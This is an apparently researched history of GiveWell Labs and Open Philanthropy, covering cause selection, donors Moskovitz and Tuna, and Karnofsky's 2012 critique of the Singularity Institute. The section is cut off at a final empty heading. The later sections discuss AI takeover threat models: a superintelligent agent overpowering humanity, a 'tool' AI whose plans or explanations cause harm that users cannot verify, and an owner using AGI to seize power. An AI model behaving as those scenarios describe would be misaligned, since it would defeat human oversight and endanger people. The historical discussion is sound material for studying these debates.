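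Karnofsky saw many well-chosen problems in the casebook but few clever tactics, and his intuition was that a funder's most important choice is which sector to work in. The evidence for this is thin because, as he himself complained, the casebook includes no failures, so nobody can tell how often funders in the same sectors achieved nothing.

Still, his intuition shaped how GiveWell searched for causes. According to GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection*, most foundations choose their causes "from the heart" and become analytical only afterwards, when they plan a strategy and pick grantees. GiveWell set out to choose causes more carefully, looking for large, fixable problems that markets, governments and other philanthropists were unlikely to solve.

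In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (May 2012), Karnofsky named four areas to start with: global health and nutrition, scientific research, the incentives academics face (which he called *meta-research*), and global catastrophic risks. Of the 82 foundations he had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation and one on biological threats. None worked on any other catastrophic risk except climate change.

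Some supporters worried that GiveWell was spreading itself too thin, or that it couldn't stay systematic and transparent in areas where little could be measured. Karnofsky (2012), in *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction*, acknowledged the second risk. But he argued that GiveWell would have a weak case for asking all philanthropists to be more systematic if it managed this itself only in the field where measurement was easiest.

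GiveWell and Good Ventures also tried to learn from large foundations by *co-funding*, or paying for part of a project that another funder had found. Good Ventures' *Co-Funding with the Gates Foundation* describes the first attempt. Gates Foundation staff offered ten projects, ranging from a $250,000 study of prizes for improving breastfeeding practices to a $35 million campaign against drug-resistant malaria in Myanmar. Good Ventures gave $1 million to the malaria campaign because it seemed the most likely to produce data on its own impact and because the Gates Foundation's malaria team clearly wanted the money.

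Karnofsky reported in *GiveWell Labs Update* (April 2013) that these projects were hard to evaluate both before and after the money was spent. The case for them rested largely on the partner foundation's judgment that they were worthwhile. But he did learn that *program officers*, the staff who find and recommend grants, work mostly by networking with people in the field and making their own priorities known.

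This was *active funding*, in which the funder helps develop a strategy and finds partners to carry it out (Karnofsky 2013, *Challenges of Passive Funding*). GiveWell had preferred to choose among other people's plans. But when its staff asked charities what they would do with more money, many had no clear answer and asked Karnofsky what agenda he wanted to fund. If charities plan around what funders will pay for, an important problem that no funder cares about will have few good proposals.

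This matters for AI risk because a funder who accepts active funding can commit to a problem without backing the main charity already working on it, and can later help build other organizations.

### Slow progress and the move to San Francisco

*GiveWell's Plan for 2012* (Karnofsky, 2012) ranked GiveWell Labs first among the year's priorities. In the April 2013 update, GiveWell acknowledged that it had spent less time on Labs than it had hoped. Much of the time it did spend went to meta-research, which Karnofsky already knew something about from using academic studies.

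The main problem was that GiveWell had planned to do enough of its traditional research to "meet demand" and spend only the remaining time on Labs. As Karnofsky (2013) acknowledged in *GiveWell's Plan for 2013*, there is no limit to how deeply one can study a charity. He and Hassenfeld spent much of 2012 on questions such as whether mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide on bed nets. Hiring was also slow. GiveWell had hoped to have eight full-time employees by the end of 2012, but it had five, plus one part-timer, according to its review of the year.

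All this extra research left the recommendations almost unchanged. The only new top charity was GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people and had only recently become established enough to recommend. Karnofsky (2013), in *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*, took this as a sign of diminishing returns and guessed that the best opportunities lay elsewhere. He had worried that donors wouldn't follow, but over 95 percent of the people who answered a survey were open to at least one kind of research outside GiveWell's traditional work. About 70 percent were open to political advocacy or global catastrophic risks. (These were people who already followed GiveWell and chose to answer, so the survey says little about donors in general.)

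GiveWell finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013 and began sharing an office with Good Ventures. According to its *Self-evaluation*, GiveWell moved mainly to work more closely with the foundation and to meet rich donors in Silicon Valley, who seemed less committed to particular charities than those in New York. The move helped an existing partnership. In June 2012, Karnofsky (2012) had written in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organizations planned to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped, while each kept control of its own money. By May 2013, Tuna was an active partner in the investigations, and Good Ventures was the first intended audience for the recommendations.

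### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

GiveWell had started by looking for the best charities, and GiveWell Labs for the best projects. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (May 2013) switched the focus of GiveWell Labs to *causes*. He defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people working on them are likely to interact, and where judging many of them requires knowledge of the same subjects.

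GiveWell Labs organized its giving by cause mainly because isolated projects were very hard to judge. When GiveWell considered a grant to the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical research, staff already knew its work well but still had to survey the other funders in the field to understand its situation. In less familiar areas, their opinion of a project could change quickly with each new piece of information. Nearly every major foundation also organized its giving this way.

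Karnofsky planned to ask the same questions about every cause: "What is the problem?", "What are possible interventions?" and "Who else is working on it?" They correspond to three criteria that the organization still uses:

- **Importance:** how many individuals the problem affects, how deeply, and how much good a major success would do. Coefficient Giving counts lower odds of a global catastrophe as one kind of good, alongside gains such as better health and higher incomes.
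- **Neglectedness:** how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other major philanthropists.
- **Tractability:** how likely it is that more money would lead to real progress.

Karnofsky wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability, but he didn't combine these criteria into a score. He expected to make judgment calls and explain them. Neglectedness is the criterion most open to doubt, since other funders may have overlooked a cause or may have examined it and found nothing worth funding.

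None of the three questions requires a charity that can count the lives it has saved, so research on a future technology could now qualify.

### The stages of investigation

GiveWell investigated causes at three depths. A *shallow* investigation took around 20 hours, though some took much longer, and covered the basic facts about the problem, the options for addressing it and the other funders. A *medium-depth* investigation took about three months and involved many conversations with people in the field. Karnofsky had hoped to hire contractors for this stage but couldn't find suitable ones. By March 2014, GiveWell had completed 19 shallow investigations and 2 medium-depth ones (GiveWell, 2014).

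A *deep* investigation was likely to involve giving money away. Ideally a program officer would work on one cause full time, but GiveWell had no staff to spare and wasn't ready to hire anyone. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, therefore proposed learning through grants and consulting contracts of roughly $100,000 each. Fifty of them would cost $5 million, a fraction of a percent of what Good Ventures expected to give over its lifetime. He thought the money worth spending even without investigating every grant in advance, because GiveWell was shorter of staff time than of money. This was a considerable change for GiveWell, which had historically insisted on investigating every grant thoroughly.

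In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) listed seven candidates for deep investigation: labor mobility, geoengineering research, criminal justice reform, factory farming, open science, malaria control, and the history of philanthropy. AI risk was not among them. He chose the seven partly for what GiveWell could learn from them and didn't expect the list to stay the same.

GiveWell's work on criminal justice reform in the United States, for example, began with conversations in which Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and others said it was an unusually good time for reform. State budgets were tight, crime had fallen, and conservatives were taking an interest in what had been a progressive issue.

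The medium-depth report, GiveWell's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014), covers all three criteria. On importance, the United States held about 2.2 million people in prisons and jails, and staff thought locking up more people would do little for public safety. On tractability, more than two dozen states had passed reforms since 2007, and staff guessed that cutting prison populations by about 10 percent was a reasonable near-term aim. On neglectedness, foundations spent a little under $60 million a year on the field. Little of it supported the ideas of researcher Mark Kleiman, who thought swift, certain and short punishments deterred crime better than long sentences.

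Karnofsky (2014), in *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, conceded that some causes had higher stakes and others were more neglected. Criminal justice reform stood out because it offered an opportunity that might soon pass. GiveWell also chose it as the first cause for deep work partly for convenience, since staff already had leads on possible grantees.

The largest early grant came in July 2014, when Good Ventures agreed to give $3 million to a Pew Charitable Trusts project that helps states rewrite their sentencing and parole laws. According to Open Philanthropy (2014), Pew forecast that its reforms would leave prison populations an average of 11 percent lower after five years than they would otherwise have been, mostly by preventing growth. In Arkansas, which had 16,147 prisoners in 2010, Pew predicted 16,279 in 2015 with the new law and 19,222 without it. The law's estimated benefit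 therefore depended entirely on the forecast of the prison population without it. Staff examined the Arkansas model and found clear limitations, but they did not closely check the effect on crime, though they would have for one of GiveWell's top charities.

GiveWell's main goal for 2014 was to make substantial commitments to a few causes in US policy and global catastrophic risks. It expected to have a staff member work on each cause for several years and to make $5 million to $30 million a year in grants. The criminal justice program officer, Chloe Cockburn, joined in August 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform Strategy*. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere 2022) put the program's total grants from 2013 to 2021 at about $200 million.

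### The new name

On 20 August 2014, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. "Open" meant open to many possible causes and open about the work. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, gave two reasons for the new name. GiveWell and Good Ventures were partners and wanted a name that didn't belong to either of them. The work had also become very different from recommending charities backed by strong evidence, and a separate name was a step toward possibly splitting the two into separate organizations.

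In 2014, a reader of GiveWell's blog asked how much the new project should benefit from GiveWell's reputation. Karnofsky replied that people should know the project's staff were capable of GiveWell-style analysis, but shouldn't assume that such analysis supported every position it took. He thought some readers would trust both GiveWell and the new project, while others would trust GiveWell far more.

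At this point the Open Philanthropy Project was only a brand, with a logo and a basic website. It had no employees of its own, and the people who worked on it were still formally part of either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

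## The donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and their part in choosing causes

The fortune behind Open Philanthropy came mostly from Facebook. Dustin Moskovitz helped start the company in 2004 with Mark Zuckerberg, his Harvard roommate, and became its first chief technology officer. He left in late 2008 to found Asana, which makes project management software. Forbes put his wealth at $8.1 billion in December 2014, according to the Washington Post profile *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (Cha, 2014).

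In 2010 Moskovitz signed the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away at least half of their wealth. He named no causes in his pledge letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* (2010), but wrote that over the next few years he and Tuna would look for those "to which we can make the most leveraged contributions".

Cari Tuna was then a reporter in the Wall Street Journal's San Francisco bureau. She had met Moskovitz on a blind date in 2009, and they married in 2013. Because he was working long hours at Asana, Tuna took on the job of figuring out how to give the money away. She left the Journal in 2011 to do it full time, and that year the couple founded Good Ventures, with Tuna as president.

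Most people told Tuna to pick a cause she felt strongly about. She didn't find this helpful, because she wanted to do as much good as possible in any field. Then she read *The Life You Can Save*, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that rich people are obliged to give and to give effectively, and uses GiveWell as an example. A mutual friend introduced Tuna to Holden Karnofsky. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason* (2018), they met for Sunday brunch and talked about iodine. Adding iodine to salt costs very little and prevents a common cause of intellectual disability, and Tuna wondered how many other causes were as promising and as neglected.

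Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, she announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for a deworming charity, GiveWell's top two recommendations. She hoped that Good Ventures would help reduce poverty and improve the lives of disadvantaged people, and she didn't mention catastrophic risks.

### Who researched and who decided

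Because each organization controlled its own money, GiveWell could recommend a grant but only Good Ventures could make it. The two organizations kept a single list of priorities, and if someone brought Tuna an idea in an area that GiveWell was handling, she passed it to GiveWell rather than evaluating it separately. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that they had not yet had a disagreement they couldn't resolve. By 2016 Good Ventures also held the lease on their shared office and donated GiveWell's part of it, according to GiveWell (2016).

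Tuna did a lot of the early research herself. In 2011 she started a list of possible causes in a Google Doc, which grew into a spreadsheet with hundreds of entries, including malaria, the arts and nuclear security. In late 2014 four people, including Tuna and Karnofsky, were investigating these causes full time. Tuna posted notes on more than 100 conversations with funders, charities and academics. That November she invited about a dozen policy experts to a hotel in Washington to comment on projects she was thinking of funding. Susan Urahn of the Pew Charitable Trusts, a Good Ventures grantee, told Cha that Tuna "takes nothing at face value".

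As the staff grew, Tuna spent more of her time approving other people's proposals. Karnofsky described the process in June 2017 at an event that GiveWell (2017) transcribed. A program officer set the strategy for each cause and wrote up each proposed grant, including predictions with probabilities. Karnofsky and Tuna then asked critical questions and gave final approval. Each program officer aimed for a certain mix of grants, measured in dollars:

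- **About 50 percent:** grants that Karnofsky and Tuna would make themselves after hearing the case.
- **About 40 percent:** grants that didn't fully convince them but that they could imagine supporting if they knew more.
- **About 10 percent:** grants at the program officer's discretion, even if the case made no sense to them.

Karnofsky said the test for the first group was whether they would make the grant "if it was our money", and added that it was Tuna's money.

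This gave program officers considerable freedom within a cause, but they usually joined after others had chosen it. Tuna, Karnofsky and their colleague Alexander Berger led the work of choosing causes, so Tuna probably had more influence over which problems to work on than over individual grants.

Moskovitz's part is harder to trace. He was one of Open Philanthropy's five directors by January 2018, and Tuna told Cha that he had "more of a natural appetite for risk" than she did. The couple also gave outside the process, contributing $5 million to Zuckerberg's effort to reform schools in Newark and announcing $20 million in 2016 to help elect Democrats.

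### What they said about AI risk up to 2017

The public record is limited. The encyclopedia article *Good Ventures* dates an investment in Vicarious, a company working on AI, to August 2012, but investing in an AI company is not evidence of concern about AI's dangers.

Tuna's 2014 interview with Cha is the most informative source. Tuna said the couple had wanted to consider "anything that could seriously derail humanity's progress", including asteroids, and to think about future people as well as those alive today. Cha listed AI among several candidates, framing it as a question of who should think about what happens if computers become self-aware. That framing has little to do with the value alignment problem, which doesn't depend on self-awareness. Cha reported that biosecurity looked like one of the most promising areas.

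A year later, *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil, 2015) listed AI risk among the causes the couple was funding but quoted neither of them on it. Tuna did say that "we don't think there is an objectively best cause".

Karnofsky made the detailed public arguments about AI. Tuna shared final approval of grants, so she must at least have been willing to fund AI work. But these statements don't show whether the donors pushed for it or accepted what their staff recommended.

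### A fortune to give away within their lifetimes

The couple did not want to leave a permanent endowment. "We intend not to have much left when we die," Moskovitz wrote in 2013. In GiveWell's *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be recommending more/larger grants?* (November 2015), Karnofsky worked out that giving away several billion dollars over the coming decades would require hundreds of millions a year at the peak. In 2014 Good Ventures had given only about $15 million to GiveWell's top charities and $8 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

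Karnofsky saw good reasons to give faster. He thought that helping people sooner lets them help others, that young fields need money to grow, and that the best opportunities might disappear as the world gets richer. Staff could have recommended far more by investigating less, but he chose to hire first, because a program officer he trusted could recommend tens of millions of dollars a year with little supervision. Twenty of them could bring the total above $400 million, and he had "an easy time imagining" more than $1 billion a year. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (September 2026), the organization was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

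A funder with several billion dollars and decades to spend it has more reason to support a field that has few researchers now but may need far more money later. AI risk was such a field at the end of 2016. Karnofsky had seen few opportunities to give there, but he thought there might be billions of dollars' worth within several years.

### How high to set the bar

Donors who can give later have to weigh each grant against what the same money might do in future. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set two limits. The first was an annual budget of 5 percent of the available capital, which is the minimum that American private foundations must pay out and roughly what the couple could expect to earn on their investments after inflation. If the available capital was close to Forbes's estimate of more than $9 billion, the limit was about $450 million a year, far more than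 the staff could spend.

The second limit was that a grant should do significantly more good than giving the same money directly to extremely poor people, as the charity GiveDirectly does, because donors could give away very large sums this way for decades. GiveWell assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to a person's income. The average American's income was about 100 times what a GiveDirectly recipient consumed in a year, so a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to the recipient. A $1 million grant that mainly helped Americans therefore had to produce more than $100 million in benefits for them.

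In the first comment, Evan Gaensbauer asked how this benchmark could apply to global catastrophic risks when even their probability is disputed. GiveWell had already exempted grants made mainly to learn about a new cause, so the benchmark did little to limit early giving on AI risk.

GiveWell also worried that if Good Ventures fully funded GiveWell's top charities, other donors would stop giving to them. It recommended that Good Ventures cover either all of the most urgent needs ($24.9 million) or half of a larger set of needs, whichever was more, for a total of about $44.4 million. *GiveWell and partial funding* questioned what beliefs could justify holding money back. One possibility was that Open Philanthropy expected its last dollar to do more good than a gift to the top charities, which the critique called "a bold claim".

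In December 2016, Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, tentatively made that claim. He imagined four ways in which the last dollar might turn out to do five times as much good as GiveWell's top charities:

- He might come to give much more weight to people in the distant future.
- He might come to give much more weight to animals.
- An outstanding cause, such as AI risk or biosecurity, might come to need billions of dollars.
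- Something he hadn't thought of might turn up.

If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one coming true would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Even if saved money did no good if none came true, it would be worth about 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a gift to the top charities today.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. If the four possibilities always came true together, the chance would be only 10 percent, and saved money would be worth 0.5 times as much as a gift today, plus whatever it achieved in the other 90 percent of cases. The first and third are related, because anyone who cares more about the distant future has more reason to worry about AI. Karnofsky called the calculation very rough and his conclusion an "unstable guess".

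In *GiveWell*, Hoffman argued that if the claim was true, Good Ventures should stop funding the top charities, or at least cut its support until the claim was no longer true. Karnofsky recommended $50 million for them anyway. He didn't want to cut off charities every time his views shifted, and he worried that unusual causes might look best to him only because he was "misguided in a fundamental way". He wrote that if the fortune were his, he would feel he was falling short morally by saving it for speculative projects on AI and giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor.

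### The objection to concentrated power

Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, so it can easily become the dominant funder of any cause it chooses. The Stanford Social Innovation Review described this happening in farm animal welfare, on which the animal protection movement had spent at most $25 million a year. Starting in late 2015, Open Philanthropy gave $47 million to 50 nonprofits in 24 countries, and its funding shifted the movement toward reforms such as cage-free eggs and away from strategies such as promoting veganism.

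The same danger existed in AI risk, where fewer people could judge the work. In his June 2017 talk, Karnofsky called himself and Tuna "non-experts". To measure progress, he planned to ask Open Philanthropy's technical advisors how good the field's researchers and their research were. He also cited a paper written mainly by those advisors as an example of the work he wanted more of. A few people could therefore influence both what got funded and what counted as good research.

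Grantees are also unlikely to correct a funder who can pay for their next project. Karnofsky told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours (2018) an old joke that once you become a philanthropist, you never tell a bad joke again.

Open Philanthropy responded mainly by publishing its reasoning so that outsiders could find mistakes. This sometimes worked. After an activist group argued that hens might be no better off outside cages, the analyst Ajeya Cotra spent the equivalent of six weeks reviewing the evidence. She still supported the campaigns but wrote that Open Philanthropy should have done a more thorough review earlier. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist on GiveWell's board, called its "preposterously long and complex blog posts" a virtue. But publishing its reasoning didn't give anyone else a say in its decisions. Open Philanthropy also didn't disclose its operating costs, and Tuna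 wouldn't tell O'Neil how much she and Moskovitz were putting into Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring in other donors. In April 2015 Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and his fiancée, Kaitlyn Trigger, committed $750,000 over two years. Ten percent would pay for operations, and the rest would go evenly to all of Open Philanthropy's grants. GiveWell reserved a desk for Trigger, who planned to come in about two days a week. In *Statement from Kaitlyn Trigger & Mike Krieger* (2015), the couple called the arrangement "a highly efficient way to learn".

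The partnership did almost nothing to spread power. The couple's contribution equaled less than 0.01 percent of Moskovitz's fortune, and they didn't expect to choose among the grants. They had suggested the partnership themselves; GiveWell hadn't been looking for such partners. Trigger later ran her own fund, which focused on criminal justice reform.

Other donors became important much later. In 2025 the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune had supplied most of the $7 billion given as of September 2026, Semafor reported.

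### How they describe these choices now

Tuna and Moskovitz point out in *Our Story*, a letter from the fifteenth year of their foundation Good Ventures, that they began working on pandemics and powerful AI years before COVID-19 and ChatGPT drew attention to those risks. Starting early doesn't show that their grants reduced either risk. They also write that they are "far from having all the answers".

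Tuna still defends choosing causes by how much good the money can do. In an Associated Press interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy ran, she said that following one's passions was a valid approach, but that if every major donor did so, philanthropy would miss "some of the biggest opportunities to help others".

The couple has also had a financial interest in AI. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that they had moved a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Tuna said they also wanted to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

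## The 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky began to study the Singularity Institute more seriously in 2011, mostly in his own time. GiveWell was starting to plan GiveWell Labs, and more of its followers were asking him about donating to the Institute.

### The 2011 interviews

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other Institute staff. The Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in slightly more, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. It had no immediate plans for extra money, though staff thought a project to build a friendly AI could eventually cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky therefore asked what to tell existing donors, and whether the Institute was, in investors' terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

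Karnofsky already accepted much of the Institute's argument, but he doubted the team. He wanted to see them succeed at something that many people had tried and few had managed, and he suggested commercial products. He reasoned that if they understood AI unusually well, they should be able to build better speech recognition or translation software along the way. The staff replied that publishing general knowledge about AI might help someone else build an unfriendly AI. Instead of developing products, they were trying to get papers into academic journals. Both sides rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation.

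Karnofsky next spoke with Jaan Tallinn, whom the staff had named as a supporter. They talked by phone in May 2011, with Dario Amodei on the call, and emailed until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Tallinn estimated at least a 10 percent chance that an AI disaster would kill everyone. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where you would look for a cure even if it might be too early to find one. Karnofsky thought it probably was too early, and compared working on AI safety in 2011 to trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that steps that seemed to defuse it might set it off.

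Tallinn thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two decades, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable. But Karnofsky expected people to build many powerful specialized programs first, and thought one of these would probably make the Institute's work obsolete.

The emails also contain the first version of his best-known objection. He asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions would have to take any of them. He imagined a "Google Maps AGI" and wrote a short program for it. The program goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes by what the user wants, and reports the highest-scoring action. It has no instruction to acquire more computers or rewrite its own code.

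Tallinn agreed that such a system was possible but worried that, to answer a very hard question, its prediction step might need powerful parts that had side effects on the world. He also pointed out that a programmer could easily add a loop that repeatedly queries the system for the best next step and carries it out. Karnofsky thought this was probably right, but he expected the owner of such a system to be cautious about letting it act on its own. He was more worried that an owner would use it to develop superweapons and take over the world, which research on friendly AI wouldn't prevent.

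Near the end, Tallinn summarized what he took to be Karnofsky's view, that the first AGI would almost certainly be like Google Maps, *and* have no side effects, *and* never be used to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn gave this less than a 10 percent chance because it had too many "ANDs". Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough. A year later, Karnofsky made the same complaint about the Institute's scenario.

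Karnofsky's friends in technical fields often found the idea intuitive, and none of the Institute's supporters had an answer that satisfied him. According to the 2016 Open Philanthropy document, he came to suspect that experts who ignored the Institute had this counterargument in mind.

### The case against a "Friendly" AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He posted it in May, only on Less Wrong, and took sole responsibility for the arguments, though his colleagues agreed with the conclusion. Amodei, Beckstead, Tuna and Luke Muehlhauser read a draft. Muehlhauser was the Institute's new executive director and later worked for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky hoped that someone would change his mind, the Institute would improve, or its donors would find better uses for their money.

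He began by summarizing the Institute's case. In the next 20 to 100 years, someone might build a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would probably have a *utility function*, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and would reshape the world to get the highest score. People could not stop it. Since human values are a tiny subset of possible values, it would essentially wipe out humanity unless its designers took great care. The Institute wanted to develop a theory of how to make the utility function "Friendly".

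Karnofsky's first objection was that the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI would probably fail even if the Institute did everything right. If it produced what looked like an airtight proof that its AI was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong participant, about cryptography, where researchers have spent decades learning to prove systems secure and still find that a proof is wrong or that it defined "secure" wrongly. He added that an AI could have the intended values but a false picture of the world, and people might not notice until it had changed a great deal. He also argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this plan allowed no trial run.

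He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 percent figure. The objection is also an odd reason to ignore AI risk, since it only counts against the Institute's remedy. If the best possible team would probably fail to make such a system safe, the danger is even greater than the Institute's plan implied.

### Tool AI and agent AI

The second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no reason to trick anyone into taking its advice. Karnofsky called this a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*, which acts on its own answer. Both start with the same calculation:

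| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Use data set D to find the action A that scores highest on measure P. | Explain the result to the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. |
| **Agent** | Use data set D to find the action A that scores highest on measure P. | Carry out A. |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky believed that they could do this with nearly all existing software, so he thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default. He distinguished a tool, which would have no goals to contain, from an "oracle", which the Institute's writings usually presented as a dangerous agent locked in a box. People could use a tool to study how to build a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

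Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. One was that an AI would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. He said a tool could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Another was that the AI would become an agent by rewriting its own code. He said a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of Friendliness, so the right response was security measures to stop them.

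His third objection was that the Institute's scenario needed too many things to go a particular way. Its theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before specialized programs had changed the world or made the theory obsolete. The scenario also assumed that an AI could be intelligent without being friendly, but in practice programmers often couldn't tell these apart. They judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it did affect the risk of extinction, it would increase that risk.

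He had other doubts, such as whether AGI was close and whether a powerful AI would attack people or negotiate with them. He wrote that he would have found the Institute's case strong if those had been his only objections.

### The objections to the organization

Karnofsky also judged the Institute as an organization, which mattered more than usual because it wasn't following a proven approach. It still had few impressive endorsements. Supporters named Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as endorsers, but Karnofsky had watched both speak and thought they disagreed with the Institute's specific views. Thiel, for example, seemed to want faster innovation in general. The Institute also set few goals that it could clearly fail to meet.

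Karnofsky was especially bothered by the Institute's apparent belief that its staff and supporters were more rational than other people. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, the Sequences, but he didn't think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't show that their writer could play. He thought the best evidence would be unusual success, and that without such evidence the belief gave the Institute an excuse to dismiss critics as less rational. Its core staff also seemed to him to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI.

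Karnofsky also pointed to a 2009 theft of $118,803, about 22 percent of the Institute's $541,080 budget that year. The loss suggested a serious failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

Despite his criticisms, Karnofsky called reducing global catastrophic risks, particularly those that might cause human extinction, "a relatively high-potential cause" and said that GiveWell Labs planned to investigate it. But he didn't think donors should support an organization just because it was the only one working on their cause. He suggested that they put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later, and wait for better options.

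### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser agreed with much of the criticism of the organization. In a comment on the post, he listed changes since September 2011, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and closer checks on the bank accounts. When another member of the Institute replied that the improvements had needed money, Muehlhauser wrote that many of them came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies* and that the real barrier had been "a gap in general rationality". He had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he arrived as an intern in April 2011.

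Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012) conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and had not tried hard to get them, and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. Two former employees had stolen money from the Institute, which had won court judgments against both for the full amount but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

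He defended the time the Institute spent on blogs and conferences, arguing that it had to build a community before it could find the few million dollars a year and the exceptional mathematicians that research on friendly AI needed. He also denied that the Institute's case depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what people like, that research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and that few people were doing it. This argument is much simpler than the scenario Karnofsky attacked, and it doesn't depend on any particular theory of Friendliness.

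Karnofsky accepted that his criticisms had less force against a broader mission. But he replied that a charity with a narrow task is easier to check, so one that aims to reduce AI risk in whatever way it can has to be more impressive overall. He compared the Institute with every charity that wanted donations, whereas Muehlhauser mainly compared it with the few that worked on AI risk. A reader asked what kind of organization would pass Karnofsky's test, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors held back their money. The question mattered because Karnofsky's advice to wait was useful only if someone was going to start a better organization.

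### Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI

Yudkowsky (2012) answered the second objection in June, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought a safe tool would require nearly the same expertise as a safe agent, because their difficult parts are similar. Both need a model of the world, a way to work out what people want, and a way to find good plans among far too many to check one by one. A tool also has to explain its plan. If it recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to verify that the sequence would work and have to trust the tool.

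The explanations could themselves do harm. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. The program only displayed information, but it chose that information by a measure that left out what the patient wanted.

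*Tools versus agents* (2012), a response on Less Wrong, made a related point about Karnofsky's second step. It argued that a dangerous plan would look more like a list of emails to send and laboratories to fund than like "kill all humans", and that the user would depend on the tool's own summary to know where these steps led.

Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Computers move data in memory without human approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. People stay involved mainly where they still do something better than the machine. He added that many experts had their own "obvious" solutions to AI safety and that hardly any of them had proposed this one, so the Institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss it. He questioned the 90 percent chance of disaster by asking how Karnofsky could know in advance what 100 brilliant people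 would miss.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the proposal more precise with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The program would compute the best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals concern only its own sensory input, and that its internal picture of the world could be unrecognizable to people. Even a readable system would need information about which effects people care about. A plan to rescue your grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a program without information about the value of music might not report the loss.

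Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, but its map still lets people check the route. He said developers had made software's output checkable in this way many times, and he didn't see why AGI would be different. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favorite comparison. His own counterexample was the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and could provide almost no explanation for its recommendations. But he admitted that his own plans for a friendly AI also required programmers to understand parts of it, and that this might be where they would fail.

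### Which objections survived

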